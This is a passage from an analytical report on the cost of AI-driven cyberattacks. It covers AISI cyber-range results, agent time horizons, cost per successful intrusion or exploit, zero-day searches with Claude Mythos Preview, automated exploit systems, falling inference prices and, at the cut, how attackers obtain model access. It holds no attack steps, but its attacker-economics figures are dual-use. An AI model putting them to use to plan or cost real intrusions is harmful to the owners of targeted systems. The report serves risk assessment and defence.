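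The successful runs were long. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The agents spent this time forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which suggests that it used roughly 22 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens would probably have made all 12 successful runs fail.

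### Budgets and time horizons

Time horizon is another measure of what an agent can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed it for software tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

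Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied this method to hacking with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens per task. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

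*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the model was given 10 million tokens, five times the original budget, to retry the tasks it had failed. At the recent rate of progress, an increase of that size takes about ten months. But some of the increase came from the second attempt and would have appeared even without the larger budget. A fair test would also have repeated the tasks the model had solved, because it might have failed some of them the second time. The 10.5-hour figure is therefore probably higher than the model would reach in a single attempt with 10 million tokens.

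Horizons from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 measurement that gave the best models a horizon of 6 minutes and a doubling time of about 5 months. Going from 6 minutes to 3.1 hours would take five doublings, or about two years at that rate, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex only eight months later. Much of the difference must come from the tasks and the way the models attempted them, since the earlier test allowed only one attempt at each task.

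AISI calculates its own horizons using a stricter standard of 80% success and a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's six longest tasks each take experts more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt under the cap, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the cap. With larger token budgets, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, because its longest task takes only 12 hours.

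### How far the pattern extends

AISI mentions METR results which suggest that success may stop rising at high token budgets on some software engineering tasks. Measurements by McFadyen and colleagues on tasks other than hacking give this some support. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the highest level in common use. The last column converts each gain into b, in percentage points per tenfold increase.

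| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
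| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Of the two software benchmarks, scores rose by 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which is a lot given that the token budget grew by little more than a third. All six models were still improving there at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curve is almost flat. So the log-linear rise is not a general law, and its slope has to be measured for each kind of task. The parts of an attack that consist of ordinary programming may gain less from extra tokens than the parts that involve searching for a way in.

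The evidence for whole intrusions comes from very few networks. The early ranges were small and weakly protected. Zero Energy is better protected, but it has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most company networks. Zorz lists two further caveats from AISI: a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to shield them, and the testers had to turn off a Windows security feature. However, the agents could have done better with improved software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance.

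The Last Ones and Cooling Tower networks had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests that measure only attack leave out any help AI gives defenders.

The formula does not include the risk of detection, which grows with every hour an attack runs against a live defender. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and removing an intruder each hour (an invented figure), an attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go undetected 45% of the time, compared with only 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra.

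## What a successful attack costs in computing

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost $168. Every run succeeded, so a success also cost roughly $168. Most agents fail on some runs, and their operators pay for those runs too. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting a model's cost per success, with failed runs included, alongside its success rate.

A low success rate can look like a lack of ability even when a success is cheap. Irregular gives the results of one leading model on two of its own challenges:

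| Challenge | Success rate | Average run | Average successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a disclosed flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The price of a success in the second challenge was 135 times the $7.15 obtained by counting only the successful runs. Successful runs are cheap because the agent stops when it reaches its goal, whereas failed runs can continue to the turn limit (1,000 in this challenge and 100 in the other).

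Both costs per success are rough estimates. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends that testers then report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

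### Why the curve falls and then rises

The cost per success also depends on the token budget. AISI and Irregular both found that, on difficult challenges, it falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget, hardly any runs succeed, and the attacker pays for many failures. A larger budget lets more runs finish, so the cost per success falls. AISI explains that it later rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve.

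AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million can show the effect. Suppose that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, and that a run stops as soon as it succeeds. The number of tokens spent per success is then:

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|
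| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 129 million |

The average cost of a successful attack is lowest when each run is limited to about 3 million tokens. Beyond that, another dollar spent on an unfinished run is less likely to produce a success than the average dollar spent so far.

But the calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so every attempt at those tasks with a budget of 3 million would fail.

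Testers who use a single large budget can therefore overestimate what an attacker would pay. Irregular's $965 figure may be such an overestimate. If every successful run in that challenge finished within $10, an attacker who stopped all runs at $10 would have paid at most $240 per success. AISI recommends calculating the cost at several budgets and looking for the lowest.

### Three prices for one run

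Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Cost estimates for one such run range from a few hundred dollars to $12,500, mainly because they are based on different token prices.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gives the highest figure, $12,500, which is the cost of 100 million tokens at $125 per million, Mythos Preview's list price for output. But an agent processes far more input than it produces output, and the list price for input was $25 per million. If 10% to 25% of the tokens were output and none of the input was cached, a run cost $3,500 to $5,000.

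*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) starts instead from prices that AISI published in July 2026. A run of 100 million tokens on the same kind of range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, so the same token usage would have cost about $425.

| Assumption | One run | Ten runs | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at the output price | $12,500 | $125,000 | $41,700 |
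| 10% to 25% output, no caching | $3,500 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $50,000 | $11,700 to $16,700 |
| Five times the cost of an Opus 4.6 run | $425 | $4,250 | $1,400 |

The lowest estimate has the best support. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, so 100 million tokens of uncached input would have cost $500 before counting output. A bill of $85 is possible only if most of the tokens came from the cache. CloudPrice lists cached input for Mythos Preview at a tenth of the normal input price, so caching would have cut its bill too.

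Other long agent projects use tokens in a similar way. cybertronai's *Cost Rollup* itemizes the cost of a project that used 1.13 billion tokens, of which 94.5% were cached input and less than 1% were output. At Mythos Preview's prices, 100 million tokens in that mix would cost about $570.

Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimates $880 per run. He also starts from the cost of an Opus 4.6 run but adds an allowance for the extra tokens that the later, harder steps would need. That allowance looks too high, since both models had the same limit of 100 million tokens. A third-hand report suggests a lower cost. According to Digital Today, The Information quoted a British tester as saying that Mythos might cost only about twice as much as Opus in practice, because it works more efficiently.

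AISI has not published the price of a run that finished The Last Ones, so $425 is an estimate. The success rate is even less certain. It could be from 7% to 65%, so each success could cost between about $650 and $6,000.

AISI thinks a human expert would need 20 hours for this attack, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the British rates Bowley uses ($125 to $190 an hour). Bowley concluded that the human was cheaper, but he assumed 14 hours of work and a higher price per run. At $425 per run and 20 hours of human work, the model is probably cheaper, but its success rate is uncertain enough that the human could still be cheaper. An Opus 4.6 run took around 10 hours, and an attacker can start ten runs at once, which is harder to do with experts.

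A model that is cheap to run doesn't always make a successful attack cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model finished The Last Ones, so neither has a cost per success there. But on the shorter AISI tasks where DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both succeeded every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

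### Searching for unknown flaws

An attacker searching for a zero-day doesn't know whether there is one to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes such a search by Anthropic in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Agents examined the source code in about a thousand runs, with different agents concentrating on different files. The search cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network.

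The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Someone who wanted a flaw this serious would have had to budget for the whole search. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 50 in all, the average cost was under $400 per finding, which is a better guide for an attacker who can use whatever turns up. A similar search in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several important flaws.

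These totals exclude the cost of human checking. Anthropic used another agent to filter the reports, then paid security professionals to examine the most serious ones before telling the software's maintainers. An attacker can skip some of this work because a program crash is easy to detect automatically.

Most criminals also gain little from a flaw until they can use it to break into a machine. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an outsider could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did write exploits that require an existing account on the machine.

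Researchers disagree about whether a cheaper model could have done the searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented. Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more flaws in spring 2026, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the increase may partly reflect heavier spending.

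The programmer antirez tried weak models on the OpenBSD flaw and found that they noticed suspicious code without understanding how two separate errors combined to cause the crash. If he is right, whoever checks a cheap model's reports would still have to do much of the work. Epoch AI likewise thinks that Mythos Preview is better at searching mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Both of these advantages save more human time than computing.

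### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Once an attacker knows of a flaw, the next cost is developing an exploit for it. Heelan's QuickJS experiment of January 2026 gives some idea of this cost for a zero-day in a small program. AI agents solved most of his scenarios in less than an hour, at up to about $30 per run.

The hardest scenario combined several modern defences. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours to get past them, at a cost of about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, and he puts the true cost, including the unsuccessful agents, nearer $150. That estimate is based on a single success. It leaves out another agent's earlier search for the flaw and Heelan's own work building the test environment and automatic checks.

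Attackers who use n-days, which are flaws that are already known, don't have to pay to find them. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. If no attempt cost more than that, the average cost per working exploit was under $2,000, including failed attempts. The typical cost may have been lower, since Carlini and colleagues chose this exploit as one of the two that best showed the model's abilities.

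The Linux kernel is a hard target, and exploits for other software can be much cheaper. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-Genie, a group of agents that tries to reproduce disclosed flaws and write exploits for them. Its developers tested it on 841 flaws with a limit of $5 each. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes VulnSage, which tries to write exploits from alerts about possible flaws in Java and JavaScript code. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests an agent that looks for four common types of flaw in packages of reusable JavaScript code, then tries to exploit any it finds. Quantro Security published the largest set of results, covering 3,029 disclosed flaws, in *The $3 Exploit* (2026) and the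 accompanying study.

| System | Reported computing cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | about $2 per success, up to $4 per failure | Successes and failures separately |
| VulnSage | $0.97 per alert | All attempts, whether or not they succeeded |
| Node.js agent | $0.089 per package, $0.050 per exploit | All packages; total cost divided by working exploits |
| Quantro's agents | $2.83 per exploit (median) | Working exploits |

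Only the $0.050 figure follows Irregular's definition, and it is lower than the cost per package because one package can yield several exploits. For CVE-Genie, the cost per success depends on how often it fails. Including failed attempts, each success costs about $6 if half of its attempts succeed and about $14 if a quarter do. Dividing VulnSage's $0.97 by its success rate gives its cost per success.

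Larger budgets would not necessarily help with such simple flaws. In the Node.js tests, the agent spent similar amounts on the packages it exploited and those it didn't.

The median comes from Quantro, a vendor that offers tools for measuring the danger it describes. Callahan (2026), in *The $3 Exploit*, reports that the company's agents produced working exploits for 2,183 of the 3,029 flaws, or 72%. If a failure cost as much as a typical success, the cost per success would be about $4. The true average could be higher, because the median doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest cases were.

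The test counted an exploit only if it failed against the repaired version of the software and if harmless input did not set off the success signal. Another company, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results, though it was also Quantro's research partner. The flaws were mostly in open-source software that the agents could run in an isolated copy, so the 72% probably doesn't apply to disclosed flaws in general.

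Most of the flaws that Quantro's agents exploited (89%) were not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Some may have been too much work for human attackers to exploit but may be worth exploiting for $3. Others may be in software that hardly anyone runs, or give access to nothing of value, so a cheap exploit for them would change little.

### What the bills leave out

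An exploit that works on a test machine needs much more work before an attacker can rely on it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat bugs, demonstration exploits and complete exploit chains as the same product. A chain combines several flaws and techniques and must give the attacker access or control under real operating conditions. According to public reports, brokers pay millions of dollars for chains that work against modern phones and browsers. The paper warns against assuming that these prices will fall to the cost of inference.

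Human time is another omission, and it can cost more than the tokens. Crosley describes a session from an Anthropic report of September 2026, in which a researcher used the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash to turn the public details of a fix in the Chrome browser into a working exploit chain. The model ran for eight hours and cost $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on the work. At Bowley's rates, those 20 minutes would cost $42 to $63, two to three times as much as the model. Free tokens would therefore cut the total by only a quarter to a third. This was one successful session, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

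Attackers also have to choose their targets. In Irregular's tests on web flaws, most successful attacks cost less than $10 and many cost less than $1, but the agents were told which site to attack. The cost at least doubled when the agents had to choose their own targets.

Real attackers need servers that the police can't easily trace to them, and an agent that tries to stay hidden may need more tokens or succeed less often. Irregular adds that costs differ between attackers. An experienced group that has built good software around a model may pay less per success than the testers did, while a novice who can't reproduce the testers' set-up would probably pay more.

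Some attackers need a high chance of success within a few attempts, even if each success costs more. An intelligence agency is in this position if a failed attempt would alert the victim and close the way in. Suppose one agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while another costs $5,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each success costs an average of $1,000 with the first agent and about $5,600 with the second. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would choose the first, and an agency with one chance at an important target would choose the second.

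## How fast the price of a given capability falls

How much a given attack will cost in a year or two depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Published estimates range from about 1.2-fold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they track different prices.

### List price, price at fixed capability and cost per task

The list price of a class of model, such as a provider's best or cheapest models, is what the provider charges per token. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus cost $30 per million tokens, for a mix of three input tokens to one output token. The same mix costs $8 with Opus 5.5. The list price of an Opus model has fallen less than fourfold in more than two and a half years, although the newer model can do far more.

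The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model cost $0.12 per million tokens, for the same mix of input and output tokens, and beat GPT-4's original score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. These prices come from a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

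The cost of a whole task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so it can rise even as tokens get cheaper. In a hypothetical example from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, so the better result costs ten times as much as the old one did.

An attacker who wants to repeat a known attack needs to know how fast the cost of the whole task falls for a fixed level of capability. List prices are much easier to look up but are a poor substitute for that rate.

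### Why the measured rates differ

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, every 1.55 years for mid-tier models and every 3.59 years for flagships. The fits are weak, with time explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices. Because the tiers are partly defined by price, a model that becomes much cheaper can drop into the tier below, which makes the price of each tier look steadier than it is.

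Epoch AI's data to early 2025 show much faster falls because they hold performance constant instead. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The top figure seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions, which fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. Few prices keep falling that fast for a whole year. Epoch AI also counted only the price per token, which made models that reason at length look cheaper than they were.

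Gundlach and colleagues at MIT corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software and is the most similar of the three to hacking, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

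Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. When a level is new, only a few expensive models reach it, and smaller models and rival companies can still undercut them. Tiny models reached the older levels long ago, so those prices have less room to fall. If hacking follows the same pattern, attacks that only the strongest models can carry out today will get cheaper faster than attacks that cheap models can already carry out.

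Epoch AI has since published a more careful estimate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing in general. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) repeats Roodman and Bye's most striking example, in which the cost of scoring 75% on the science questions fell from $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in less than 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the average.

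*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, gives the highest recent estimate of how fast prices fall across a range of capabilities. Based on measured costs per task, it estimates that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

| Source | What stays constant | Period | Yearly fall |
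|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Tier of model (economy, middle, flagship) | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold, 1.2-fold |
| Epoch AI | Score, counting only the price per token | To early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, counting all tokens used | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Score, counting the cost of reaching it | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
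| CatalystNeuro | Level of capability, counting the cost per task | Year to August 2026 | About 30-fold |

None of these benchmarks tests hacking, and the evidence on hacking is thin and uneven. AISI found that later open-weight models matched closed ones on hacking tasks at 1/45 of the cost in one comparison but only 2/5 in another. Newer models have also needed fewer tokens to exploit smart contracts, the programs that control cryptocurrency. Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast prices fall, because developers can train small models to do well on familiar kinds of test. For hacking, a price drop of between 3-fold and 13-fold a year seems a reasonable guess, with 40-fold as a fast case for capabilities that are still new.

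### What customers paid in 2026

Most customers pay much less per token than the list price for new input, mainly because of caching. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, calculates an effective price from what American businesses spend. In April 2026, that price averaged $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.42 for GPT-5.5. Both had a list price of $5 for input and at least $25 for output.

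Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price across all models fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's April data give an average of $0.72, so either most of the fall came within weeks of the peak or the two averages were calculated differently. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, splits the figures by provider. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's fell 22% to $0.90.

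Part of this fall came from price cuts. OpenAI, for example, has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. But customers also moved to cheaper models, and the leading models' share of tokens dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September. An attacker who needs a leading model gains nothing from that move.

List prices for the most capable models have often risen. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, shows OpenAI's flagship prices falling and then rising, while Google's tripled each year. In May 2026, OpenAI charged $5 for input and $30 for output with GPT-5.5, and it now charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A higher price doesn't necessarily mean a model costs more to run. Du notes that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a rival. DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little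 if reasoning were inherently that expensive.

### Are agents becoming more expensive?

Flagship models also tend to use more tokens, so the cost of running a task on them has risen faster than their price per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell.

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord raised the same concern about agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart showing how the time horizon of several models grows with spending per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

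At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). They cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a human 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take a human an hour and a half, its full horizon, and it failed half of them. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that the newest abilities are too expensive for practical use when they first appear.

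Ord acknowledges several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, he did not plot cost against release date, and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of the older o1, so the estimates were probably too high. His method may also overstate the hourly cost because it divides the spending limit by the model's horizon, while the limit has to cover the longest tasks the model can complete, which are longer than the horizon.

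Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to this essay and a related one. Its main objection is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures leave out how much cheaper the same work becomes later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, but that is still about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

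Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord asks about the newest capability and Epoch AI's answer is about an existing one. Data from Gundlach and colleagues show both trends. For hacking, this would mean that each new kind of attack starts out expensive, perhaps more expensive than the last, and becomes cheap within a few years. Well-funded attackers could use it first, and the faster its price fell, the sooner others could use it too.

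### How long an attacker has to wait

Suppose that an attack costs C in computing today, failures included, and that the cost falls r-fold each year. After t years it costs C / r^t. An attacker with a budget of B can afford it once this equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

The table shows the wait in years for an attack that costs $10,000 today.

| Yearly fall (r) | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $100 | Budget of $10 |
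|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 40-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio of cost to budget, so even large differences in budget produce fairly short delays. At r = 10, an attacker with twice the money waits 3.6 months less, and one with a hundred times the money waits two years less. An error in C has a similarly small effect. The estimates of the cost of one success on The Last Ones with Claude Mythos Preview range from $650 to $6,000, a ninefold difference that shifts the date by less than a year at r = 10. The value of r matters more, especially when r is low. Raising r from 3 to 5 shortens the wait for a $100 budget by 16 months, while raising it from 10 to 13 shortens the wait by less than three months.

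The formula gives the date when the budget equals the average cost of a success, but an attacker with exactly that much money will often fail. If attempts are independent and each has a small chance of success, a 95% chance of at least one success costs about three times the average. At r = 10, an attacker with the same budget would have to wait almost six more months for the price to fall enough.

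C also covers only computing. If the attack needs $200 worth of servers and stolen passwords, and these don't get cheaper, its total cost will never fall to $100. Better defences could also slow the fall in cost. Suppose they double the number of tokens the attack needs each year. If the cost of computing falls 10-fold a year, the attack's computing cost then falls only 5-fold a year, and the attacker with $100 waits 2.9 years instead of 2. If the victim repairs the flaw in the meantime, the attack will no longer work.

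### Cheaper tokens or better models

An attacker with a fixed budget can benefit from progress by running the same model for longer or by switching to a better one. The log-linear formula, S = a + b × log10(N), gives a rough comparison of the two options for The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack.

When the price per token falls tenfold, a model can complete b more steps on the same budget, or about 5.8 more for Opus 4.6. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completes 8.1 more steps than GPT-4o, which was released 18 months earlier. Opus 4.6 would gain the same number of steps from a 25-fold fall in token prices.

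However, a million tokens cost $4.38 from GPT-4o and $10 from Opus 4.6, assuming three input tokens for every output token. The price of 10 million GPT-4o tokens would therefore buy only 4.4 million Opus 4.6 tokens. With that many, Opus 4.6 would complete about 2 fewer steps than with 10 million, if its line also holds at that budget. The gain from switching models would then be about 6 steps, almost the same as the gain from a tenfold price fall. Caching could raise or lower this figure somewhat.

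Adjusting for cost also narrows the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 about 16, but a Mythos Preview run cost about five times as much. With five times the tokens, Opus 4.6 would average about 20 steps if its trend continued, so most of the gap would disappear at equal spending. However, of the two models, only Mythos Preview ever finished the whole attack, and an unfinished attack has no value to many attackers.

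The comparison also depends on which model the attacker starts with. If it is a model like GPT-4o, which gains little from extra tokens, only switching to a better model helps. The switch also makes later price cuts more useful.

Regressions by Gundlach and colleagues allow a similar comparison outside hacking. They estimated how much scores rise with spending, and how much they rise over time when spending stays the same. For a model that starts at 50%, their results imply the following scores:

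| Benchmark | Ten times the spending | Eighteen months later, same spending |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67% | 79% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 82% | 96% |

On all three benchmarks, waiting 18 months raises scores more than spending ten times as much. Some of the gain over time comes from cheaper tokens rather than better models. The spending column compares different models at different prices, which is not quite the same as running one model for longer. On AIME, spending more made little difference, because a model that cost $0.10 to test reached roughly the same score about three months after one that cost $1.00.

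The 13-fold yearly fall in price overlaps with the gains from better models, so adding the two together would count some progress twice. The price of a given capability falls largely because developers keep releasing smaller models that can do what larger ones did. An attacker therefore has to keep switching models to get the full benefit, because staying with the same model brings only its provider's price cuts and the savings from cheaper hardware.

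### What could slow or reverse the fall

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. The cost of hardware for the same performance drops by about 30% a year. Better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, lower the price about threefold a year. Most of the rest seems to come from competition, which forces providers to accept lower margins. Du attributes almost none of the fall to hardware, so the split is uncertain, but both studies attribute most of the fall to software.

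Lower margins are the least durable of these causes, since providers can't sell at a loss for long. Tunguz thinks OpenAI sold its flagship model at a loss for a while, and expects providers to raise prices when they are short of cash. Without further cuts in margins, better hardware and algorithms would still lower costs about 4.3-fold a year, and an attack that costs $10,000 would cost $100 in a little over three years. If algorithms also stopped improving, the same drop would take about 13 years.

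Algorithmic progress could slow because models may have a minimum useful size. Epoch AI expects that models below some number of parameters won't work well as general agents, however skilfully developers train them. Small models that imitate larger ones also seem less reliable outside familiar tasks. That could matter a lot in a long intrusion, where the agent has to handle unfamiliar systems and recover from its own mistakes.

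Computing power may also become scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the past year, but demand could outgrow even that. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. One company's researchers are a tiny part of the market, but if ordinary businesses increased their use at even a fraction of that pace, providers would have to raise prices or ration access.

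Memory and financing could also limit supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage would directly raise the price of running models. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need outside money to keep building at that pace. But its case study of Anthropic concluded that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle.

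A shortage would probably affect the strongest models most. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at the same time on leading models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. Attackers need only a very small share of either, so a shortage would affect them mainly by raising prices. A single doubling of computing prices would delay them by 3.6 months if costs otherwise fell 10-fold a year, or by 7.6 months if costs fell 3-fold. Costs would stop falling only if computing prices kept rising as fast as better software reduced the computing each attack needs.

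## How attackers get access to capable models

The costs given so far assume that the attacker pays the same prices as an honest customer. In practice, attackers have four main ways to reach a capable model. They can open an ordinary account, download an open-weight model, steal someone else's access, or buy stolen access from a reseller. Stolen access can cost far less than the list price, while an attacker whose accounts the provider keeps closing pays more:

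effective price per token = P + A / T

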